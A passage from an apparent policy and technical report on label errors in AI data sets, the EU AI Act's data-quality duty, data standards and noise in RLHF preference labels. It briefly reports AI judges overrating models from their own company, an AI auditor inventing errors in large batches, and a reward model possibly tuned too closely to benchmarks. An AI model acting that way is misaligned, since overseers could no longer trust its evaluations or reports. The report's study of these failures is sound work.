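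*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) reports costly label errors in wildlife records from Kenya, where investors pay landowners for conservation based partly on the diversity of species that cameras record. Labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species to the record, while confusing two common, closely related animals has little effect on the diversity score. The score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts checked them.

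Each group of people needs a separate error rate for the same reason. If a tenth of the patients come from a hospital where 11% of the labels are wrong, and the rate elsewhere is 1%, the overall rate is 2%. The auditor's own reliability can also differ between groups. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes toxicity classifiers that too often flag harmless statements about minorities and too often miss implicit abuse. Edwards and colleagues therefore correct each group's rate using the auditor's sensitivity and specificity for that group.

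Separate limits require more checking, since 299 clean labels in each of 20 groups come to 5,980. They also make false alarms more likely. With a producer's risk of 5% per group, a data set with acceptable labels in all 20 groups would fail in at least one group 64% of the time. A provider should therefore choose in advance the classes and groups in which errors would do the most harm, and it can check every label in very small groups.

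Error rates per class can also help identify why labels are wrong. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, examined which classes language models confused when labelling texts under two published guidelines. They found rules that were vague or contradicted each other, problems that correcting individual labels would not have fixed. Rewriting those rules reduced the errors on new texts.

### Random and targeted audits

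Auditors find far more errors per hour when they use methods such as confident learning to pick out suspicious labels than when they check labels at random. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had bad labels. But the error rate among suspicious items differs from the rate in the whole data set, and Klie and colleagues still consider random sampling the best way to estimate the overall rate.

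An auditor who checks both suspicious labels and other labels can estimate the overall error rate by weighting the two results. Suppose a program marks 1,000 of 10,000 labels as suspicious. The auditor checks 200 of these and finds 100 wrong, then checks 200 of the other labels and finds four wrong. The raw error rate is 104 in 400, or 26%. But suspicious labels make up only a tenth of the data set, so the right estimate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%, or 6.8%.

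Lin and colleagues automate this. After each check, their program updates its predictions of where errors are likely and uses them to choose the next label, but every label keeps some chance of selection. The statistical guarantee holds whenever the auditor stops. To estimate the error rate of the 33,403 Kenyan labels to within two percentage points, the program needed a median of 603 checks, compared with 814 when it chose labels at random. An older method with the same guarantee needed 4,021. On a data set of news text, the program had almost no advantage over random selection (281 checks against 293), and Lin and colleagues expect small gains wherever uncertainty is spread evenly. They also treat the experts' labels as the truth, which would be risky for breast biopsies.

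For most providers, it is enough to clean the data with targeted checks and then draw a new random sample to estimate how many errors remain. A sample drawn before the cleaning would not reflect the corrections.

### Language models as label auditors

A language model can check every label in a large data set. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model's labels cost 100 to 1,000 times less than people's. The study used four models to check four data sets whose labels record whether one text is consistent with another. The models disagreed with between 17.5% and 39.4% of the labels. Experts examined these disagreements and found that between 6.2% and 21.2% of all the labels were wrong. In the data set with the fewest errors, only about 28% of the labels flagged by the models were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two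 thirds of the flagged labels were wrong. The experts did not check labels that the models had accepted, so these error rates are minimums, as in the benchmark audits.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. Its creators had produced the labels partly with GPT-4. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated the 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals, and a new label generally counted only if at least four copies agreed. The researchers found that at least 27% of the original labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

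Three physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves, one physician per case. They agreed with 74% of the new labels and 20% of the old ones. The new labels are clearly better, but about a quarter were still wrong in these hard cases. Ye and colleagues point out that five copies of one model can misread a scoring rule in the same way, so a vote among them would not reveal the mistake.

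AI auditors also miss many errors. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge of automated customer transactions caught about a fifth of the defects. In one batch it flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover the true defect rate from an auditor that flags nothing.

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in research papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 50% when it read one paper at a time but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported errors that did not exist. The study tested documents rather than labels, but a provider could plant wrong labels in the same way to measure its auditor's sensitivity. The test will overestimate sensitivity if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

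Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of AI judge make many of the same mistakes.

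These common mistakes are most harmful when the auditor resembles the model under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Suppose the auditor and the pneumonia software both mistake old scars for pneumonia. If the label is wrong in the same way, the auditor leaves it alone and the software's wrong answer is counted as correct. If the label is correctly "clear", the auditor flags it, and if the provider then changes it to "pneumonia", the label becomes wrong and the software's measured accuracy rises.

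Asking a model about a claim and its opposite can expose some mistakes even when the correct answer is unknown, because a model that affirms both must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* notes that a mistake that models make consistently produces no contradiction. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the labels that the AI auditor accepted. If all 299 labels in a sample are correct, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the accepted labels are wrong.

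### Costs, and why test labels come first

At two minutes per film, a radiologist needs about ten hours to check 299 labels and 100 hours to check 3,000. If three radiologists read each film and discuss their disagreements, the time at least triples. Either check would still take far less time than the 6,700 hours two radiologists would need to reread all 100,000 films. A provider could hardly argue that a ten-hour check was not "possible" under Article 10(3). It could more plausibly argue that it was not possible to prove an error rate below 0.1% in every group.

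If money is short, the provider should spend it on checking the test labels, because test sets are usually much smaller than training sets and the same errors can do far more damage in them. In the example with 500 ill patients, mislabelling 2% of the healthy patients lowered a perfect model's measured sensitivity by 27.5 points. In training data, the same errors would do little harm if they were spread evenly across the healthy films. A model that learned these labels perfectly would change its answer only for films with a true pneumonia probability between 49% and 50%.

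Ye and colleagues measured how label errors in MedCalc-Bench affect both scoring and training. Scoring four leading models with the original test labels understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 points. Training a small model on the original labels instead of the recalculated ones lowered its accuracy by 8.7 points on the same test questions, and by 13.5 points on the 50 that physicians had answered. The 8.7-point figure may be too high, because the same procedure produced both the recalculated training labels and the labels used for scoring. Still, these losses are large, and they show that training data also need a limit on label errors.

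The provider could sensibly set a strict error limit for each important class in the test data, derived from the system's purpose as above. For training data, it could accept a higher overall error rate if no important class or group greatly exceeds that rate. Article 10(3) sets the same criteria for both kinds of data, so the provider would have to justify the difference by the cost of further checks and by evidence that the remaining training errors have little effect.

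### A fixed number invites gaming

A provider that knows the limit can meet it without correcting any labels. It can double the data set by adding films that are easy to label, which roughly halves the error rate, or it can delete the difficult films. It can also choose a lenient auditor or repeat the audit until the data set passes. Under the plan with 390 labels, a batch with an error rate of 3% has a 10% chance of passing in one attempt, but a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten. A fixed limit can also be unfair to an honest provider whose films are unusually ambiguous.

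Some of these tricks are easy to block. The provider can write down the sampling plan, the groups and the definition of an error in advance, and let an outsider draw the sample. It can also keep the results of every audit, including failed ones. Setting a separate error limit for each class makes padding harder, because adding clear films of healthy patients does not change the share of positive labels that are right.

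Having no numerical limit would not prevent gaming either, since a provider could measure its error rate and then call it acceptable. Unless a standard or a regulator sets the limit, the provider should derive one from the purpose. A batch that exceeds the limit should stay out of use until somebody has corrected it. A batch below the limit may still need work if most of its errors have a single cause that the provider can easily correct.

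## Can standards and documentation turn the phrase into a checkable duty?

A provider has to set its own limit on wrong labels unless a standard or a regulator sets one. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard for data sets since 2024, and other organisations have published ways to measure data quality. These documents mostly explain how to count errors and leave the provider to decide how many are acceptable.

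### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Companies do not have to follow it, but if they do, authorities must presume that they comply with the parts of the law it covers unless the authorities can show otherwise. For the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, write these standards through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

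This presumption begins only when the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, not when the standard is published. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law.

How much a provider gains depends on what the standard contains. If it specified how many labels to check and how to derive an error limit from the system's purpose, the provider of the pneumonia software could show its sample and its calculation, and nobody would have to work out anew what "the best extent possible" requires. If the standard only defined how to calculate an error rate, the provider would still have to justify the rate it found.

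### Where the data set standard stands

The draft European standard for data sets is prEN 18284 ("prEN" means it is not yet final). Work on it began on 5 September 2024, according to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a project page of DIN, the German standards institute. The standard is meant to define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and "correctness", which closely follow the criteria in Article 10(3). It is also meant to cover any data and any AI technology, so it seems very unlikely to set a single maximum error rate for all uses.

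Davenport, who leads the working group writing the draft, described its structure as of June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). One part covers raw data and another covers annotations, the committee's word for labels. Each part has clauses on bias and on "poisoning", which means deliberate tampering. The separation makes sense because good raw data can have wrong labels, as when a sharp X-ray is labelled with the wrong diagnosis.

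Another part covers how developers use data sets, especially the "semantic independence of testing data". This could matter for labels, because a test set of new patients is not fully independent if the same program extracted both its labels and the training labels.

Davenport also explained why the group was not standardising the rule, then in Article 10(5), on using sensitive personal data to correct bias. The committee had little earlier work to build on and did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". "To the best extent possible" is a similar phrase. Engineers can agree on a formula for correctness much more easily than on how much money a provider must spend to improve it.

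The standards are late. The Commission originally asked for them by 30 April 2025. It pressed for the "long-overdue" documents at a committee meeting that November, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization*, a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed prEN 18284 as under development. By then the committee had published EN 18286, on quality management systems for the Act.

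CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a shortcut the standards bodies adopted to save time. National members comment and vote on a draft in a stage called the enquiry. If the result is positive, the bodies skip the formal vote that normally follows, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. A country that approved the draft but thought its definition of a label error was too weak might therefore see the first version published with that definition unchanged.

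Other standards in the series suggest how long the process may take. The quality management standard entered its enquiry in autumn 2025 and was published by July 2026, at most about nine months later. The cybersecurity draft entered its enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its publication date. If the data set standard entered its enquiry in January 2027 and took nine months, it would be published in October, leaving the Commission about two months to review it before the rules for hiring tools start to apply on 2 December 2027.

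If no standard is ready, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, which create the same presumption. In October 2026 it proposed to clarify when it may use them, as part of a plan to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Without a standard or common specifications, providers must show directly that they meet the wording of the Act.

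Standards also raise the question of who should decide how many wrong diagnoses a data set may contain. This is partly a judgement about acceptable harm to patients, but the people writing the standard are mostly technical experts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

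### What the international standards measure

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have published a series on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259, and Part 2 covers measurement. ISO/IEC's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025) lists 23 characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness and portability.

Part 2 has an annex that compares its characteristics with those of an older standard, ISO/IEC 25012. Under that older standard, data are accurate if they "correctly represent the true value" of what they are intended to describe. It distinguishes two kinds of accuracy:

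- **Syntactic accuracy** means that a value is one of the permitted ones. The label "pnuemonia" fails.
- **Semantic accuracy** means that the value is the right one. The label "pneumonia" on a clear film fails, although it is syntactically perfect.

A program can check the syntax of 100,000 labels in seconds. Checking their meaning requires a reference standard, such as a panel of radiologists. A provider that reports an accuracy of 99.9% should therefore specify whether it measured syntax or meaning.

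The stated scope of Part 2 includes a data quality model, a set of measures and guidance on reporting, but not minimum scores. Since the document is meant for every type of organisation, users would have to choose their own targets in any case.

CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 2 as a European standard in May 2025 without changing it. Adoption alone does not make it a harmonised standard, so a provider that follows it gets no presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless the Commission cites it for that purpose.

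Two further parts concern organisation. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* describes requirements for managing data quality, and *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* describes common processes for ensuring it, including labelling training data. They can help a provider write the procedures Article 17 requires, but a provider can follow those procedures and still give labellers a bad guideline.

### ETSI's 18 metrics

ETSI, a third European standards body, went further towards concrete numbers. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) provides definitions and formulas for 18 properties of data, one of which is label quality. It is a technical report, so nobody has to comply with it. The formula is

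label accuracy rate = (labels that match the gold standard / labels assessed) × 100%

The "gold standard" is a set of answers that experts have validated. In ETSI's example, an auditor checks ten labels on images for self-driving cars. Each label has a class, such as "pedestrian", and a box drawn around the object. Two labels name the wrong class, and one box overlaps the experts' box by 0.88, below the required minimum of 0.90. The other seven labels are correct, a rate of 70%.

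ETSI sets a limit for each box in the example but none for the rate of correct labels. The formula also has no margin of error. If seven out of ten sampled labels are correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so a provider would have to calculate the margin itself.

ETSI tried the metrics on two real data sets, and the results show that a perfect score can be misleading. One set holds 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, each labelled by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. To test the labels, ETSI checked the 153 people who had gained more than $50,000 from investments, and whose total income therefore had to exceed that amount. All 153 had the right label, and ETSI recorded a "label consistency" of 100%.

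That check covered less than 0.5% of the records, and those were the easiest ones. It could not detect that a shop worker listed as a high earner in fact earned $30,000. ETSI acknowledges that calculating the true accuracy of such data is often impossible without an outside source, such as tax records.

The second set contains simulated sensor readings from jet engines. ETSI took 192 temperature readings from one engine and treated a reading as a possible error if it lay more than three standard deviations from the average of those same readings. None did, so accuracy was 100%. But a sensor that always read one degree too high would also score 100%, because the average would rise by one degree too. ETSI gives the expected range of 640 to 645 once in degrees Celsius and once in degrees Rankine, an absolute scale based on Fahrenheit on which 640 degrees is about 82 °C. This check cannot show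 which unit is right. A label check misses systematic errors in the same way if it derives the expected answers from the labels themselves.

In *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026), the chair of the ETSI committee describes the metrics as "quantitative evidence" of whether data fit their purpose. The metrics can provide that evidence if the provider publishes what it compared the labels with and how many labels it checked. These details matter more because ETSI also wants data owners to use the metrics to verify and report on their own data. ETSI recommends developing standard test procedures next.

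### Sampling in China, description in the United States

China's rules on training data set numerical pass rates. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published basic security requirements for generative AI services. Before using its training data, a company must have people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. It must also check at least 10% of the data with keywords or classifying models, with a required pass rate of 98%. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over this document's role on 1 November 2025 and still uses samples with pass rates.

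The manual check allows up to 160 bad items, and as a sampling plan it distinguishes quite well between similar error rates. A data set with 3.5% bad items would pass about 96% of the time, while one with 5% would pass about 0.2% of the time.

But "acceptable" here mainly means free of unlawful or harmful content, such as incitement or discrimination, so an acceptable item can still have the wrong label. For labels that teach a model to do its task, the 2024 document specifies a manual check of a sample from each batch and relabeling where labels are inaccurate, but it sets no pass rate. The Chinese rules show that a regulator can set a sample size and a limit on bad items, at least where it can list in advance what counts as bad, but they contain no number that Europe could copy for diagnoses.

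The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on description instead. Its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, last revised in 2022, recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the truth for each test case. If clinicians decided it, the manufacturer should describe:

- how many there were, with their qualifications and experience;
- what instructions they received and what information about the patient they saw;
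- how the manufacturer combined their opinions and dealt with disagreements.

The clinicians who set the reference standard should also not be the ones who read the images in the clinical study.

The guidance is not binding and sets no maximum for disagreement, but its questions are well chosen. A manufacturer that had to write down what each reader saw would probably notice if only some readers had seen a patient's earlier films, as happened with CheXpert.

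### What the AI Act requires on paper

Article 10(2) of the AI Act, which Davenport quotes at length, lists the subjects that a provider's data governance must cover. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the documentation's minimum contents.

| Provision | Subject | What it means for the pneumonia labels |
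|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(b) | Collection and origin of the data | The hospitals that supplied the films and reports |
| Article 10(2)(c) | Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Who or what assigned the labels, and how the provider corrected them |
| Article 10(2)(d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | Whether a label means "visible on this film" or "the patient had pneumonia" |
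| Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Possible biases and measures against them | Whether labels are wrong more often for women or for one hospital |
| Article 10(2)(h) | Gaps and shortcomings | Films that only one radiologist has read |
| Annex IV, point 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling procedures and cleaning methods | A written description of all this |
| Annex IV, point 2(g) | Validation and testing, with signed and dated reports | How the provider chose the test films and what the tests found |

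Small companies may supply the elements of Annex IV in a simplified form.

Annex IV does not require providers to state how many labels are wrong, how many people labelled each item or how often those people agreed. A provider could describe its labelling procedure in detail and cover every point in the annex without giving an error rate. It would still have a problem under Article 11, because describing how staff assigned the labels does not demonstrate that the labels meet Article 10(3).

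### What a useful record contains

Annex IV asks for the data requirements "in terms of datasheets". Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) proposed these in *Datasheets for Datasets*, naming them after the sheets that accompany electronic components. Their questions cover a data set from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance. Several are relevant to labels: creators should state whether each item has a label, whether they know of errors or noise, who collected the data, and whether they kept the raw data alongside the cleaned version. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed a related format at Google called *Data Cards*, which are shorter summaries for readers with different levels of expertise. The cards also record the reasons behind decisions that readers couldn't work out from the data.

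A record used to check labels needs more numbers than these general formats require. The example below, in which all the details are invented, is a record for the pneumonia software's test set.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure how well the software finds pneumonia on a single chest X-ray, so that radiologists can read urgent films first |
| Meaning of "pneumonia" | At least two of three radiologists saw signs of it on the film, without knowing the patient's history |
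| Items | 2,000 films from four hospitals, one per patient; no patient appears in the training data |
| Annotators | Three chest radiologists, using version 1.3 of the attached guideline |
| Disagreement | The three were not unanimous on 164 films; file B contains every vote |
| Check of positive labels | Two other radiologists reread all 123 and changed 3 to "clear" |
| Check of negative labels | They reread 299 of 1,877, drawn at random, and found none wrong; with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% are wrong |
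| Known weaknesses | Up to 18 pneumonia films may still be labelled "clear"; only 40 films come from portable scanners |
| Changes | Version 2, May 2026: 3 labels corrected; file C contains the old labels and the reasons |

An inspector can test nearly every line of this table. They can count the votes in file B to check whether the labels follow the stated rule, and draw another random sample of negative labels to check whether the claimed error rate is plausible. They could also object to the rule itself and ask why one radiologist's suspicion is not enough.

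A provider will be most tempted to leave out the entry on weaknesses. The 18 possible missed cases are less than 1% of the 2,000 films in the test set, but only 120 films are labeled positive. If all 18 are real, the labels miss 13% of the patients with pneumonia. A hospital needs to know that before relying on the software's published sensitivity.

The training data would need a different record, one that names the version of the extraction program, lists the phrases the program treats as positive, and gives the error rate for each class in a random sample of reports. If someone later discovers that the program misreads a phrase, the provider can find every affected label.

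### How practitioners handle data quality

Two studies from 2026 suggest that many companies are some way from keeping such records. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine learning, with recruitment starting in November 2024. The researchers asked which activities respondents carried out and which problems they met. They avoided direct questions about compliance because people may not admit to breaking rules.

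| Activity or problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fill in missing values | 66% |
| Align the data with the project's goals | 54% |
| Verify that data are accurate and reliable | 50% |
| Have problems with missing critical values | 43% |
| Have problems with a lack of documentation | 41% |
| Have problems with incorrect values | 33% |

Only half reported checking accuracy, and those checks included simple tests of format and range, which would not reveal a wrong diagnosis. More people filled gaps than verified values. That is slightly worrying because a filled-in value is often an estimate, so it can make the data less correct while making them look more complete. Article 10(3) calls for data that are both complete and correct. The most common motive for dealing with data problems was model performance, which 68% named.

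The researchers sent the survey to their contacts and asked them to pass it on, so the respondents are not a random sample. Almost 30% of the answers came from organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Many respondents do not build high-risk systems, and the questions concerned data in general rather than labels. The half who did not select verification may also have colleagues who do it.

The paper's table of requirements distorts the legal rule. It summarises Article 10(3) as "Datasets shall be error-free" and attributes the words "to the best extent possible" only to Recital 67, although the Article contains them too. A practitioner who relied on the table would think the duty impossible to fulfil.

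The second study, *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026), is based on interviews of about an hour each with 14 practitioners between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models in fields such as banking, health and transport, and four were compliance staff in auditing. Participants also described what their teams would realistically do in three invented situations, including preparing for an audit.

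Most participants knew the GDPR well and the AI Act less well. Many admitted that they could not produce the full documentation for an audit. One engineer could show only "what we tested last month". Another participant would have had to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools" to reconstruct the history of a data set. Responsibility was often unclear too. In one company, the technical team and the lawyers each thought the other was reviewing the procedures.

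Some teams used datasheets and similar documents, but they usually wrote them after the work and separately from it, and the documents soon went out of date. A data scientist at a bank spent weeks every year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the team's technical work in plain language.

Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the researchers had no access to the companies' systems. Still, the participants had experience with compliance, and most worked for large organisations. Smaller companies with less experience are unlikely to be better prepared.

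### Does documentation replace quality with paperwork?

The 200-page report supports the view that documentation rules produce paperwork instead of better data. Somebody spent weeks on it, and nothing in the account suggests that this work corrected any values. A radiologist would need about ten hours to check the sample of 299 negative labels in the invented record. A company that has to choose between the report and the check will probably write the report if that is what auditors ask for.

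Records can also give false assurance. The documentation for ChestX-ray14 included estimates of label accuracy, but Oakden-Rayner looked at the films and found that most of the estimates were too high. A regulator who had read only the documentation would have found it detailed and convincing.

But Oakden-Rayner could expose the errors because the creators had published specific figures and the films needed to check them. The arm and shoulder X-rays in MURA are also public, but their labels' error rate is still uncertain because MURA's creators had not defined "abnormal", which leaves the meaning of the labels unclear.

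The criticism is therefore right about documents that only describe activities. "Experienced radiologists reviewed the labels" is true whether they reread every film or glanced at ten. An inspector with the films can check a more specific claim, such as "Two radiologists reread 299 randomly drawn negative labels and found none wrong." An authority without its own radiologists may need to hire some or require an outsider to carry out the provider's audit.

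Providers can keep better records without making them longer. Labelling software can save each radiologist's vote, the time and the guideline version as the work proceeds, at almost no cost. The practitioners Wang and Groth interviewed wanted tools like this that keep documentation up to date with the data. If the provider saved only the majority label in 2026, someone writing a report in 2028 can't establish which films the radiologists disagreed about without paying them to read the films again.

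## How noisy are the judgements used to train reward models?

Chatbot developers also train on recorded votes, called preference labels. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use the scores to train the chatbot. Few of the choices can be checked against independent evidence, as a diagnosis can be checked against a biopsy. In the best-known data sets, two people disagree on 20% to 40% of the comparisons.

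### From comparisons to a reward

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps:

1. Annotators write good answers to sample requests, and a language model learns to imitate them.
2. Annotators rank between four and nine answers to each request. The developers split each ranking into pairs, which train the reward model.
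3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which converts scores into the probability of winning a comparison. If the answers A and B have the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of two gives it 88%. For each pair, the training penalty is −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model gave A 88% and the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.13. If the annotator chose B, perhaps by mistake, the penalty is 2.13, so a wrong label on a clear case has a large effect on the scores.

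In the third step, the developers subtract a second penalty, β log(π/π₀), from the score. π is the probability that the model now assigns to its answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before reinforcement learning, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its old behaviour.

### How often do annotators agree?

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after a screening test. Anthropic selected crowd workers for their writing rather than the accuracy of their labels, and let them use their own intuitions about which answer was more helpful or more harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the resulting data, which researchers still use widely. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, showed pairs from this data to 50 new people. *TaP* (2025) compares people and language models on 300 pairs. For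 *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days.

| Data | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Annotators of the training data with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT | New, unscreened annotators with each other | 77% |
| Anthropic | Researchers with crowd workers | about 63% |
| Anthropic | Wu's participants with the original labels | 56% |
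| *TaP* | People with each other | almost 80% |
| *TaP* | Language models with each other | over 90% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same people, three days apart | 68% |

Two people who chose at random would agree half the time, so 73% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.45, and 63% to 0.26. The language models' higher agreement does not make them better judges, because models often make the same mistakes.

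If every pair has one better answer and each side independently picks the worse one with probability *e*, they agree on a share (1 − *e*)² + *e*² of the pairs. Agreement of 63% corresponds to an error rate of about 25% on each side, and 73% to about 16%. But agreement would also be 63% if the researchers were always right and the crowd workers were wrong 37% of the time. Anthropic measured the 63% figure on only about 320 pairs, and its reward model also did worse than usual on those pairs.

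Some newer data sets report much higher agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily, for more than 40,000 comparisons. The developers recruited specialists for technical subjects, but they also removed much of the disagreement before calculating kappa. Three to five annotators rated each pair of responses, and the developers kept only the three ratings closest to one another. If five people answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2 on a scale where negative numbers favour the first response, the data set keeps 1, 2 and 2. The remaining ratings all favour the second response, although two of the five annotators clearly preferred the first.

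Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual answers in two data sets and found kappas of only 0.27 and 0.39. These kappas and the filtered figures cover different comparisons, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. Still, a provider that publishes agreement only after filtering tells readers little about how reliable its annotators were.

### Taste, carelessness and plain mistakes

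Zhang and colleagues also examined why annotators disagreed, and most of the causes were not errors. In 38% to 44% of the disagreements they sampled, people differed over how long an answer should be. Without a guideline on length, a vote for the shorter answer can't be called wrong. In about a fifth of the disagreements, the request was vague and each answer suited a different reading of it. Another 14% to 24% come closest to ordinary label errors, because one of the answers contained a mistake or broke down and some annotators may have missed it.

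A reward model trained in the usual way obscures disagreement among the people who labelled its data. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on majority labels, it predicted about as clear a winner on pairs that divided people as on pairs where they agreed.

The way a question is asked also produces disagreement. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ranking two answers and rating each separately can give contradictory preferences in up to 60% of cases. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) describes pairs in Anthropic's data where both answers were bad, but the annotators had no way to record this and had to choose arbitrarily.

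Many choices also seem to be weakly held. Wu asked participants to pick one of two answers and then explain their choice on a new page. Sometimes that page showed the answer they had not picked, under the words "You selected this response". Participants did not object in 91% of 200 swaps. They could not see the two answers side by side at that point and may have trusted the page. But the result casts doubt on asking annotators for reasons, a check discussed earlier, because people can give plausible reasons for a choice they never made.

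Audits of preference data mostly rely on other reward models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked pairs by how strongly reward models supported the recorded choice and judged most labels in the bottom 10% to be wrong. Reversing those labels improved training. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) cites a similar audit that found many pairs in which the rejected answer scored higher. These audits share a weakness with confident learning. If the reward model has learned the annotators' bias, it will flag labels from careful annotators who resisted that bias.

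The clearest case of wrong preference labels comes from UltraFeedback, a widely used data set in which GPT-4 rated the answers. According to Wu, a bug in the scoring program had distorted the ratings, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by reading the data, months after the release.

### Errors in the tests of reward models

Developers compare reward models on benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (2025), where a model must give the best of several answers the highest score. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flags 139 of the 1,373 RewardBench 2 questions it analysed, about 10%. The share ranges from 7% for safety questions to 21% for questions on following precise instructions. If flagged and unflagged questions are each faulty as often in RewardBench 2 as across the whole audit, about 11% of the benchmark's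 questions have doubtful labels.

Many of these labels come from a mechanical rule. RM-Bench, another such test, pairs a good answer with a copy that has factual errors inserted, and labels the copy as worse. In its hardest chat questions, the correct answer is very short and the flawed one is detailed, so the flawed one can be more useful overall. The audit flags 32% of these questions.

Wrong labels in a benchmark can also distort the ranking of reward models. Most reward models tested agreed with about 38% of the labels that the audit had identified as wrong, but one highly ranked model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78%. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them too closely.

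*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of the first RewardBench. Doctoral students relabelled 50 of the questions that strong reward models most often got wrong, and their majority vote matched 98% of the original labels. This is surprising, because such questions should be mislabelled more often than average. Perhaps most of the 50 were reasoning questions, which make up about half of the benchmark and of which the later audit flagged fewer than 1%.

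### What random flips do

Suppose that a share ε of all preference labels points to the wrong answer, at random. A reward model that is right about a share *a* of the pairs will agree with a share

(1 − 2ε)*a* + ε

of held-out labels. If ε is 25%, even a perfect reward model agrees with only 75% of them. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with about 72% of held-out labels in its helpfulness data, according to Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. With a flip rate of 25%, that would mean it was right about 94% of the pairs, and with a rate of 10%, only 78%. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate cannot tell an excellent reward model from a mediocre one.

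Random label flips shrink the gaps between scores, but with enough data they don't change the order. If people would truly prefer response A to response B 95% of the time, A should score 2.9 points higher. With a quarter of the labels flipped, A wins only 72.5% of the recorded comparisons and its lead falls to 1.0 point.

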